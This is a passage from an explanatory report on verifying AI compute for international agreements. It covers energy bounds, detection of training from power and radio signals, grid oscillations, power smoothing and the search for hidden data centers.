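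This step also requires knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips, because voltage varies with clock speed. Without that knowledge, beta stays at about 1 and the repeated run achieves almost nothing. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock, but Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of determining its speed is ready for use.

The largest proportional reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that any additional useful work uses at least as much energy per operation as a layer of a real language model. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. Each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. At that rate, the unexplained energy is enough for only about a fifth as many operations. But they tested just two versions of one layer, and they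 don't claim that useful work could never use less energy.

A chip working through the whole period cannot have the low overhead of a cold one, and the last step uses this to narrow the uncertainty in the overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Most of the remaining beta of 0.059 still comes from the overhead, and a trusted direct measurement of the overhead would cut beta to about 0.03.

All these figures are for A100s in a single cluster. The researchers could not control the clock speed, so their measurements leave out most of the effect of voltage, and even 1.16 could be too low for an operator who can choose any speed. They read the energy from a counter built into the chip. A meter on the power cable would also measure losses in the power supply and some of the energy used for cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain. On the other hand, they used only the total energy, and a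 verifier might learn more from how the power changes from moment to moment.

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to a whole data center. As a rough indication, 81,000 H100s running at their 16-bit peak for 90 days would do 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the A100 results carried over unchanged, a beta of 0.41 would leave 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in doubt, enough for a very large training run, and a beta of 0.059 would leave 3.7 × 10²⁵. A verifier with enough help to reach the lower beta could enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at such a site, but not one of 10²⁵. This fits Wasil and colleagues' caution that energy measurements might catch only large violations.

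### Without a meter or a declaration

Even the worst case of 1.16 assumes that the meter is perfect and tamper-proof and that the declared work really took place. A foreign observer has neither a meter on the chips nor a declaration. An intelligence service might estimate a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment, but that would not give it a record of the energy used. It also can't repeat work that nobody has described to it. Beta doesn't apply here, because there is no declared total to which the additional computation could be added.

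The observer has to estimate the total number of operations from the energy used, and the estimate depends on the chips and how engineers use them. Even if an agent obtained Horinger's exact electricity records, and they showed 170 MW for 90 days, the total could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming the chips ran at 20 to 50 percent of their peak speed. That is much narrower than a 300-fold range, but it covers everything the campus computed, not just one training run.

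Energy is more useful for ruling out a large run than for measuring one. Suppose the records showed an average of only 17 MW. At the rated efficiency of Huawei's chips, about 1.06 picojoules per operation, 90 days at that power would be enough for roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and real training would achieve well under that. The analyst could be fairly confident that no run of 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP took place there. But this conclusion depends on identifying the chips correctly, because the same energy would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁶ operations on chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2.

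## Can a power meter tell training from other work?

A meter that records only total energy can't show whether a data center's chips trained a model or answered customers' questions, because both jobs consist largely of the same arithmetic. A meter that records power several times a second may be able to tell them apart. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of work together, about once a second, for weeks or months. Four studies published in 2026 tried to recognize training from such patterns and mostly succeeded, but three measured only one to eight chips at a time, and the fourth simulated a data center.

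### The rhythm of training

On a single chip, each training cycle consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, which corrects the parameters. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured power ten times a second on chips that were adjusting existing models. The forward pass produced a short burst of high power. The backward pass, which involves about twice as much arithmetic, lasted longer.

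The optimizer update is the most distinctive part of a training step. The chip reads and rewrites a very large number of parameters but does little arithmetic on each, so it spends much of the time waiting for memory and draws less power. Inference has no backward pass or optimizer update.

When many chips train one model, each works on different text, and they must combine their corrections before any can continue. Their power falls during this exchange and rises when computing resumes, in a regular cycle called the iteration cadence. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing such swings, estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume a shallower dip of about 30 percent, with computing taking up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. The depth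 of the dip probably depends on how much of the exchange engineers can overlap with computing.

The swings are visible from far away because the chips' power use rises and falls together. If 10,000 chips each vary by 100 watts at the same moments, their total varies by 1 megawatt. If they vary at unrelated moments, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically varies by only about 100 times as much as one chip, or 10 kilowatts.

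Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, published power readings from a large training job on H100s and warned that swings in power draw during training could reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In Virginia, the utility Dominion recorded its grid for a year and found a rhythm of about 0.40 hertz (Hz), or one cycle every two and a half seconds. According to Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, the rhythm came from the data centers' cycle of work, although it first looked like a grid stability problem.

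### Why serving is less regular

A chip that serves requests reads each prompt all at once, in a short burst of heavy arithmetic, then generates the answer one token at a time, which takes longer and draws less power. Prompts arrive at irregular times, answers vary in length, and modern serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the work has no fixed cycle. A large site runs many such servers independently, and their power fluctuations mostly average out.

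Serving can also produce a regular power cycle, though. When Wang and colleagues kept a constant number of requests in progress, the requests started together and finished at about the same time, and then a new group replaced them, so power use repeated about once per request length. If a server generated 50 tokens a second for each request, 500-token answers would produce a cycle of about ten seconds, and 50-token answers a cycle of about one second, much like training. Ordinary customers don't coordinate their questions this way, but a company that runs a model through thousands of similar test questions might create this pattern by accident.

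### Measuring a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The probe measured the current's magnetic field, which they sampled 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings covered 17 open models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

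They used part of these recordings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples. Its several hundred decision trees voted first on whether the chip was doing AI work and then on whether that work was training. The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its examples, compared with 55 percent for always guessing "training." The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training.

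The classifier did not need such a fast probe, since it was still right 95 percent of the time at about 38,000 samples a second. But its inference examples covered only reading prompts, not generating answers, which takes up most of a real server's time. The 97 percent figure therefore applies to a somewhat artificial choice between training and reading prompts.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use, instead of an external probe. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, in groups of up to eight. Their classifier labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows correctly. It also worked on types of chip that were not in its training data, with an accuracy of at least 99.8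 percent on undisguised work.

Its false-alarm rate was 3.1 percent, which is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier would need to combine results from many periods before accusing anyone.

The bigger difficulty is that the operator controls the software that the readings pass through and could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results depend on hardware that prevents this. They also argue that energy use will always reveal training, because training on a given amount of text takes three times as much computation as running inference on it. But a verifier doesn't know how much text the chips have processed, and an inference workload that handles three times as much text can use the same amount of energy.

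### Following a drifting line

A meter at the site's power input can register the repeating cycle of a large training run, though it can't pick out one chip's optimizer update among thousands of machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector designed for this purpose. Engineers can convert a power recording into a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A cycle that repeats exactly once a second produces a narrow peak, or line, at 1 Hz.

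In a real run, the line's frequency shifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network slows the whole job. The slowdown can reach tens of percent and last anywhere from seconds to hours. This spreads the line across a range of frequencies, so a test that looks for one steady frequency over several minutes may miss it.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow faint, drifting tones. The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the strength of 23 frequencies, spaced a sixteenth of a hertz apart between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It divides each strength by the typical strength in that frame and takes the natural logarithm, so an ordinary frequency scores about 0 and one that is ten times stronger scores 2.3. Then it looks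 for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

score = (sum of the logarithms along the path − steps moved up or down) ÷ number of frames

The penalty for moving keeps the path from jumping to whichever frequency is strongest in each frame. Moving by one step subtracts 1 point from the path's score, so a move raises the score within a single frame only if the new frequency is more than 2.7 times as strong as the old one. A smaller advantage is enough if it lasts for several frames, as it would if the cadence had really shifted.

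There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the computer doesn't have to try them all. The best path to any frequency must extend one of the 23 best paths that reached the previous frame, so the computer needs to keep only those 23 at each frame. This shortcut is called the Viterbi algorithm.

Even random noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center in which one inference workload used 90 percent of the AI power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. They set the threshold at a score of roughly 0.91, which only 1 percent of these simulations exceeded. They then replaced the inference workload with a large training run.

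The detector caught every run whose cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59 percent at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23 percent at 0.4 Hz.

### How fast the meter must be

An electricity meter usually reports the average power over some interval, and averaging weakens fast swings. If the interval lasts T seconds, a swing at frequency f shrinks to this fraction of its true size:

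|sin(πfT) ÷ (πfT)|

For a cadence of 1 Hz and an interval of half a second, the fraction is 1 ÷ (π/2), or 0.64. With a one-second interval it is zero. Each reading then covers exactly one full cycle, with all of its high phase and all of its low phase, so every reading is the same. Other cadences fare differently:

| Averaging interval | Cadence of 0.5 Hz | Cadence of 1 Hz | Cadence of 1.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
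| 0.1 seconds | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 second | 0.64 | 0 | 0.21 |

In the simulations, the detector caught 94 percent of runs when the meter averaged power over half a second, but only 32 percent when it averaged over one second. Averaging over 15 minutes, as many billing meters do, would leave less than a thousandth of the power swing.

The meter must also take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. At two readings a second, any rhythm faster than 1 Hz shows up at the wrong frequency, so a cadence of 1.4 Hz appears at 0.6 Hz. This doesn't matter to a detector that looks for any line in the band. But some meters filter out rhythms faster than half their reading rate, and those would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

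Grid operators already meet this requirement with phasor measurement units, which commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. The US Department of Energy finds that these units detect slow oscillations from large data centers very well but can miss or distort much faster ones. Electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can still dampen the power swings. When simulated equipment removed at least 90 percent of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the detector caught only about half the runs.

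### From five minutes to a day

At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the periods. They compared each score with 5,000 simulated periods without a large training run and found the share, p, that scored at least as high. They turned p into a factor:

factor = 1 ÷ (2√p)

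An unremarkable period with p = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71, and a suspicious one with p = 0.01 gives a factor of 5. The verifier multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A period that outscores all 5,000 comparisons has a factor of about 35, so two such periods, or ten minutes of readings, are enough to raise the alarm.

At an innocent site the factors average 1, so if the periods are independent, the chance that their product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. Simulations of 2,000 days at innocent sites produced three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. But patterns of use at a real site may persist for weeks, in which case its false alarms would tend to cluster.

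### Checking the declared work

Classifiers need examples of training, including disguised training, and a rival may do something the examples don't cover. Kimpson (2026) tested a different approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the verifier checks that it does nothing else by recording the declared work as a reference and then looking for anything that differs from it.

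The experiment used 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200 running a small model. A monitoring program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle, reading prompts or generating answers. It then scored how unusual each five-second window was, and raised an alarm when three of five successive windows scored too high. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The program detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

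The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The chip generated answers for only about 28 minutes. The detector raised no false alarms during those minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out a rate of six an hour. A real operator would also serve many models to many customers, and the verifier would have to record every kind of declared work.

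The monitor's reliability depends on the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for almost the whole time the chip sat idle, which a verifier would at least notice. With another incomplete reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so nothing would have warned the verifier. An operator could cause the same failure by tampering with the recording. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and occasionally have the chip do some known training to see whether the monitor reacted. They would also need recordings from several days, because with a short reference from one session, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same kind of serving on other days.

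Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on these recordings. One version flagged every window of prompt reading as training. Another flagged only 2.4 percent of those windows but missed all of one hidden training run. Both had performed well on the recordings used to develop them, and the new recordings came from the same model of chip, so accuracy in one laboratory is poor evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

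### What disguise costs

All four studies also tested whether an operator could make training look like something else:

| Study | Kinds of disguise | Share caught | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 4 | At least 99 percent for three kinds, and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth | 28 to 69 percent of training speed |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 20 | 92 percent on average, and 43 percent for the hardest | No figure given |
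| Kimpson and colleagues | 8 | At least 95 percent in 43 of 46 settings, and 27 percent for the strongest version found | 93 percent more computation for the strongest version |
| Kimpson | 5 | At least 99.9 percent | No figure given |

For the first two studies, the table shows results for disguises the classifier had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught every case once it had been trained on examples of the disguise. Their hardest case assumed an opponent who knew exactly how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that looked for the optimizer update.

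The 27 percent figure for facility power applies to single five-minute periods. Over a full day, the combined test caught 87 percent of runs that used the strongest disguise. Most of the rest would probably have gone undetected however long the verifier watched, because the evidence did not accumulate.

Disguising training slows it substantially. Losing 28 to 69 percent of training speed would stretch a 90-day run to between about 125 and 290 days, and a 93 percent increase in computation would stretch it to about 174 days. A rich state might accept that, though a longer run also gives the verifier more time to find it. The 93 percent figure comes from training a model with 30 million parameters, more than 10,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody has shown that the increase would be the same for a frontier model. None of the studies can rule out a more efficient disguise that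 their researchers didn't think of.

### Innocent rhythms and irregular training

The facility-level detector looks for a rhythm in power use, but workloads other than training can also produce one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, a repetitive non-AI program and an oscillating power controller. Three classifiers that were more elaborate than the detector flagged every one of these loads as training in at least 97 percent of trials. Better analysis of the same readings can't solve this problem, because no detector can use them to distinguish two jobs that produce the same power trace.

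Some of these rhythms come from the hardware. On a real A100, the chip's power management produced a ripple at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This ripple may matter less at a large site, because independent ripples from thousands of chips should add up much more slowly than a synchronized cadence. A verifier could keep a list of each site's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments, but compiling it would require access to the equipment.

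Some training lacks the expected rhythm. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz for the power swings of large training runs. At the low end, one cycle takes 20 seconds, longer than the detector's 16-second frames. The verifier could use longer frames to look for slower rhythms, but would then follow changes less closely. Training in which the chips don't wait for each other is harder to detect. In one simulation of irregular, unsynchronized training, the detection rate ranged from 47 to 100 percent depending on the classifier.

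Reinforcement learning is a more common exception. Developers use it to improve a model that has already learned from text. The model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and the chips adjust the parameters to favor the better ones. Most of the work is generating answers, as it is in serving. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to make the open model Olmo 3, found that the chips generating answers drew about 600 watts each, while those doing the training drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent much of their time waiting for answers. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that turning the larger Olmo 3 into a reasoning model took 17 times as much energy as turning it into an ordinary assistant, mostly because of the energy used to generate answers. A verifier might therefore see little of the cadence of training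 at a site improving a model this way.

No one has yet tested the facility-level detector on a real data center. It relies on Ko and Zhu's model of training power, which they could compare with real sites only in general terms because detailed measurements are proprietary. Ko and Zhu had no model of serving, so Kimpson and colleagues made one. They deliberately made its fluctuations large but left out the regular beat that Wang and colleagues measured. The false-alarm rate may therefore be higher than the estimated 1 percent for some kinds of serving.

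The experiments on single chips can't fill this gap. On one A100, the cadence changed the power by only about 0.4 percent, since a lone chip has no others to exchange results with. A probe on one chip picks up the details of that chip's computation rather than the coordination among thousands that a facility meter registers. Cheerla similarly warns that, in data centers generally, measurements at one point in the power supply don't establish what happens at another.

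All four methods also need a sensor at or inside the site, or trustworthy readings from the chips themselves, so a foreign intelligence service could not simply adopt them. Even a correct alarm doesn't give the size of the run. If an agreement allowed training below some number of FLOP, permitted runs would also produce lines, and the verifier would have to estimate the computation behind each one. To do that, the verifier would have to measure energy again, which Kimpson and colleagues found to be a loose limit on hidden computation.

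## How far from the site can the signals be read?

American stations picked up Soviet telemetry from hundreds or thousands of kilometers away. In published experiments, researchers have read a chip's radio leakage from about six meters, and in one preliminary test from a little over ten. The power swings of a large training run can travel much farther, because they leave the building along the power lines. But only sensors connected to the same grid can record them, and equipment that protects the grid also weakens them.

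### Listening to one chip

A chip's memory clock and voltage regulators radiate weak radio waves at regular frequencies. Their strength varies with the chip's work, much as an AM station varies the strength of its signal to carry sound. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used these variations to recover the number, type and size of the layers (the successive stages of calculation) in a model running on the chip, but not its parameters.

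Xiao and colleagues used a receiver that fit in a backpack to record signals from a computer with one consumer graphics chip, at distances up to seven meters. Their program labeled each moment of the recording with the type of layer then running. The labels were about 87 percent accurate at five meters but only 42 percent accurate at seven, and the team put the working limit at six meters. Accuracy was above 90 percent from the next room, through a concrete wall. The team also ran a test from over ten meters with a dish antenna but gave no accuracy figure for it.

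The program did best when trained on the same type of chip it was tested on. When it was trained on a different generation of chip, its accuracy averaged about 70 percent. An analyst who couldn't obtain a rival's newest chip for training would have the same problem.

Parameters are much harder to recover than layers. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recorded a consumer Nvidia chip running a small Llama model with about a billion parameters. They placed an antenna 25 centimeters from the chip with nothing in between, and then 100 centimeters away behind glass. They could count the tokens the model generated because each pass through the model left a visible block in the signal.

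At 100 centimeters, Horvath and colleagues made two million recordings to look for a single parameter. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight parameters the chip was combining, which left 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. In tests on three parts of the model, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. At 25 centimeters, one million recordings gave better results than two million at 100 centimeters. They consider the long-range attack "not yet practical" and say that metal shielding would stop it.

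Both experiments recorded inference on a single chip. Neither tested whether an eavesdropper could recognize training, let alone measure how much computation a data center had done.

### What distance does to the signal

Radio waves spread out as they travel, so in open space the power an antenna receives falls with the square of the distance. Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so 60 dB is a factor of a million. Relative to the signal at one meter, the loss is:

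loss (dB) = 20 × log₁₀(distance in meters)

A larger antenna can make up for the loss, because it collects power in proportion to its area. The last column below shows how wide a dish would have to be to collect as much power as a panel 20 centimeters across does at six meters:

| Distance | Loss relative to 1 meter | Width of dish needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 meters | 16 dB | 0.2 meters |
| 100 meters | 40 dB | 4 meters |
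| 1 kilometer | 60 dB | 38 meters |
| 400 kilometers, a low satellite orbit | 112 dB | 15 kilometers |

Xiao and colleagues used both a panel of this size and a simpler antenna that collects roughly a hundredth as much power. If they reached six meters with the simpler antenna, the dishes could be about a tenth as wide. A dish a kilometer away would then need to be about four meters wide, which is feasible, but a satellite would still need one more than a kilometer across. These figures also assume a clear view of an unshielded chip. Walls, server cases and metal racks would weaken the signal further.

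Missile telemetry spread out in the same way. The CIA's RHYOLITE satellites intercepted it from roughly 36,000 kilometers up, where the loss is 151 dB. They could still detect it because the signals started out so much stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile's transmitter radiates 10 watts and a chip leaks a millionth of a watt. The missile's signal is ten million times as powerful, so the same receiver could detect it from about 3,200 times as far away. A receiver that could barely detect the missile at 1,000 kilometers could barely detect the chip at about 300 meters. In practice the chip would be even harder to detect, because its leakage is spread over a wide range of frequencies, while a transmitter concentrates its power in a narrow band.

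An eavesdropper can also average many recordings of the same operation, which strengthens the signal relative to random noise. Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 recordings for each input, a gain of up to 27 dB. Making up the 96 dB lost between six meters and 400 kilometers would take more than four billion perfectly aligned recordings. Collecting them would take about 140 years if the operation occurred once per training cycle and each cycle lasted a second, although some operations repeat many times within a cycle.

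### Thousands of chips at once

A large data center has tens of thousands of chips, all leaking at nearly the same frequencies. The chips aren't perfectly synchronized, so their signals blur together. If 10,000 chips leak equally, each contributes a ten-thousandth of the total power, which puts it 40 dB below the total. A more sensitive receiver doesn't help isolate one chip, because it amplifies the other 9,999 just as much.

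Xiao and colleagues suggested using several antennas to separate the signals of several chips, but left this for future work. Separating the signals from far away would be very difficult because, at the frequency the researchers used, an antenna a kilometer away would have to be about 600 meters wide to distinguish two chips 10 centimeters apart.

The blur hides the details of each chip's work, but it might not hide a rhythm that all the chips share. During training, their combined leakage could rise and fall with each iteration. In open space, the combined leakage of 100,000 chips would be as strong at 1.9 kilometers as one chip's is at six meters. It may therefore be physically possible to detect a training run by radio from outside the fence, but no published experiment has done so, and an operator worried about it could line the building with metal.

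Intelligence agencies may have classified equipment that can do more than the published experiments show. The CIA released Brandwein's article on telemetry about three decades after he wrote it, so outsiders can't infer much about secret capabilities from the lack of public evidence. Agencies are still subject to spreading loss, though. The easiest way around it would probably be to place a receiver within a few meters of the chips, which depends more on access to the building than on a better antenna.

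### Why the grid feels a training run

Power grids store very little electricity, so power plants must match demand from moment to moment. When the chips in a large training run pause together, the site's demand falls within milliseconds. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, has warned that a large data center's demand could drop by 300 MW in moments during training and then climb back just as suddenly, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

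Repeated swings can be more dangerous than a single large one, just as small pushes at the right moments can send a playground swing high. Choukse and colleagues, in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, describe three ranges of frequency at which parts of a grid naturally oscillate:

- Below about 1 Hz, whole regions can swing against each other over long transmission lines.
- From 1 to 2.5 Hz, neighboring generators can do the same.
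- Above about 7 Hz, the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth until the metal weakens.

The power draw of the H100 training job they measured varied mostly at 0.2 to 3 Hz, which covers the first two ranges almost completely. They compare the risk to an incident in January 2019, when a malfunctioning power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. The plant's power swing was about 200 MW, and a large training run could cause a larger one.

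Grid operators have already seen oscillations from computing sites. Slides from CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an association of grid engineers, include a list of incidents from May 2025, with one in Texas and one on Dominion's grid in Virginia. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", too fast for operators to respond in real time.

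### How far the swings travel

The best public measurement of how far such a swing travels comes from Dominion. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the utility's 0.40 Hz rhythm to a 100 MW data center whose power rose and fell by 10 to 15 MW. Engineers noticed the rhythm in July 2025, after an outage had forced the area's electricity through a single high-voltage line. At the far end of that line, the swing split among several transformers and other lines, each of which carried a negligible share. The generators at the nearest power plant showed no response.

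Recorders at the data center's own substation still showed the rhythm clearly, but its frequency changed over time. The main frequency was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024. The most common over the following year was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz rhythm appeared only after nearly a year of operation. Mishra and colleagues identified the source of the swings but not the computation behind them. A spy with a recorder on a nearby line would face the same uncertainty, and might lose the signal when the utility rerouted power.

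Much larger swings in demand might travel farther. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu simulated seven 1,000 MW data centers on a simplified model of the western North American grid. They assumed that fluctuating AI work used a fifth of each site's capacity, or 200 MW. The frequency of the grid's alternating current, normally 60 Hz, swung by as much as 0.2 Hz from peak to trough. Swings that repeated about once a second closely followed the data centers' demand.

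Generators on a connected grid run at nearly the same frequency. If a real grid behaved like the simulated one, someone could in principle detect the rhythm of training from a wall socket hundreds of kilometers away. But detection would probably be harder on a real grid. The simulation included an unstable natural oscillation at 1.06 Hz near the data centers, which amplified their swings, and the main tests included no smoothing equipment. When Ko and Zhu replaced some generators with renewable sources, the instability disappeared and the swings shrank. An observer would also have to work out which of several data centers had caused the rhythm.

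The utility is in the best position to see the swings, and American utilities may soon have better records of them. In a May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC asks grid companies to install recorders at large computing sites and to find out whether each site is used for AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing. The requests aren't mandatory, but a utility that followed them would have both a site's power trace and the operator's account of what the site is used for.

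NVIDIA warns that sudden changes in a data center's power demand can also cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers nearby. A foreign agent might therefore detect these changes by plugging a recorder into an outlet in a neighboring building, although no one has publicly shown that this would reveal a training run.

The swings normally can't be measured from another country. Some neighboring countries share a grid, but China and the United States do not, so an American agency would have to place a sensor inside China or steal a utility's records. Both methods would fail if the data center ran on its own generators and had no connection to the grid.

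### Smoothing out the evidence

Companies that build and run data centers are already trying to remove these swings. One method is to give the chips filler work whenever the real work pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that does this with unneeded matrix multiplications and slows the training job by less than 5 percent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company has used on real training jobs.

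Nvidia's GB200 systems can do something similar in hardware by keeping each chip's power use above a chosen floor. With the floor at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, Choukse and colleagues calculated that the job they had measured would use 10.5 percent more energy. An analyst who estimated computation from the electricity bill would count that wasted energy as training. The smoothing is also incomplete, since the power draw of a 100 MW job could still vary by about 20 MW. Oracle considers the hardware feature a poor long-term solution because heavy use wears it out in one to two years. Choukse and colleagues, who include Nvidia engineers, think its expected life is reasonable compared with a chip's usual five years, but they expect a better estimate from experience with real training.

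Batteries or capacitors can smooth the power without wasting so much energy. They charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute. The amount of storage they need is easy to estimate if the two phases last equally long:

energy stored = half the power swing × half the length of a cycle

A job on 50,000 chips that alternates evenly between 35 and 7 MW draws 21 MW on average. To hold the draw at that average through a one-second cycle, storage must supply 14 MW for half a second. That takes 7 million joules, or about 2 kilowatt-hours, which is 140 joules per chip. A 20-second cycle would take 20 times as much. Fast rhythms therefore need the least storage to smooth, including those around 1 Hz that Kimpson and colleagues' detector is designed to detect.

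Power-smoothing equipment could hide nearly all of the cadence. A prototype power supply described in *EasyRider* turns a sudden 80 percent drop in a rack's power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. If it worked like a simple filter with a time constant of ten seconds, it would shrink a 1 Hz swing about 60-fold, far more than the tenfold reduction at which Kimpson and colleagues' detector missed about half the training runs.

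Grid rules will probably lead more data centers to smooth their power draw. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that grid operators in Texas, Alberta and elsewhere are proposing limits on how much a large site's power draw may oscillate. When the Soviet Union encrypted its telemetry, American officials could see that it was hiding something, but a data center that installs batteries may only be following its utility's rules. A verifier could measure the unsmoothed draw by putting a meter between the batteries and the chips, but only with the data center operator's permission.

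## How small must a hidden data center be to escape detection?

Power recorders and antennas help only if a verifier already knows which building to watch. A state that meant to break an agreement would keep its data center off every list, so the verifier would have to search the whole country for it, and smaller buildings are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

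### From cooling towers to a container

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. The chips would fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field, but they would need a row of cooling towers or some large water-cooled chillers. Buildings that small rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

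Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 1 MW, would more likely have air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. A drone could take sharper pictures than a satellite, but they would show the same ordinary exterior.

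The 10 MW figure rests largely on a test of one computer program that Joshua Clymer built to detect data centers. The program found every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. With so few small sites, and none between 3.2 and 10 MW, the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their number comes from this single analysis. The test shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but a more determined search, or an intelligence agency with better equipment, might find smaller sites.

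The computing capacity of a 10 MW site depends on its chips. Such a site would hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus and about 11,800 at that of Colossus 2. As chips become more efficient, a building just small enough to escape notice will hold more computing capacity.

Electricity records could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, if the utility shares them. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's load is nearly flat. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and other data centers also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and a government list of 137 American cryptocurrency mines that average 75 MW each. At 100 kilowatts, a data center would be one of millions of similar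 customers in the United States alone. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery have to be near the building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

These estimates all assume that the operator isn't trying to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would have difficulty hiding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe this judgment as very uncertain because researchers have barely studied concealment and the abilities of intelligence agencies are secret.

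### Why most alarms would be false

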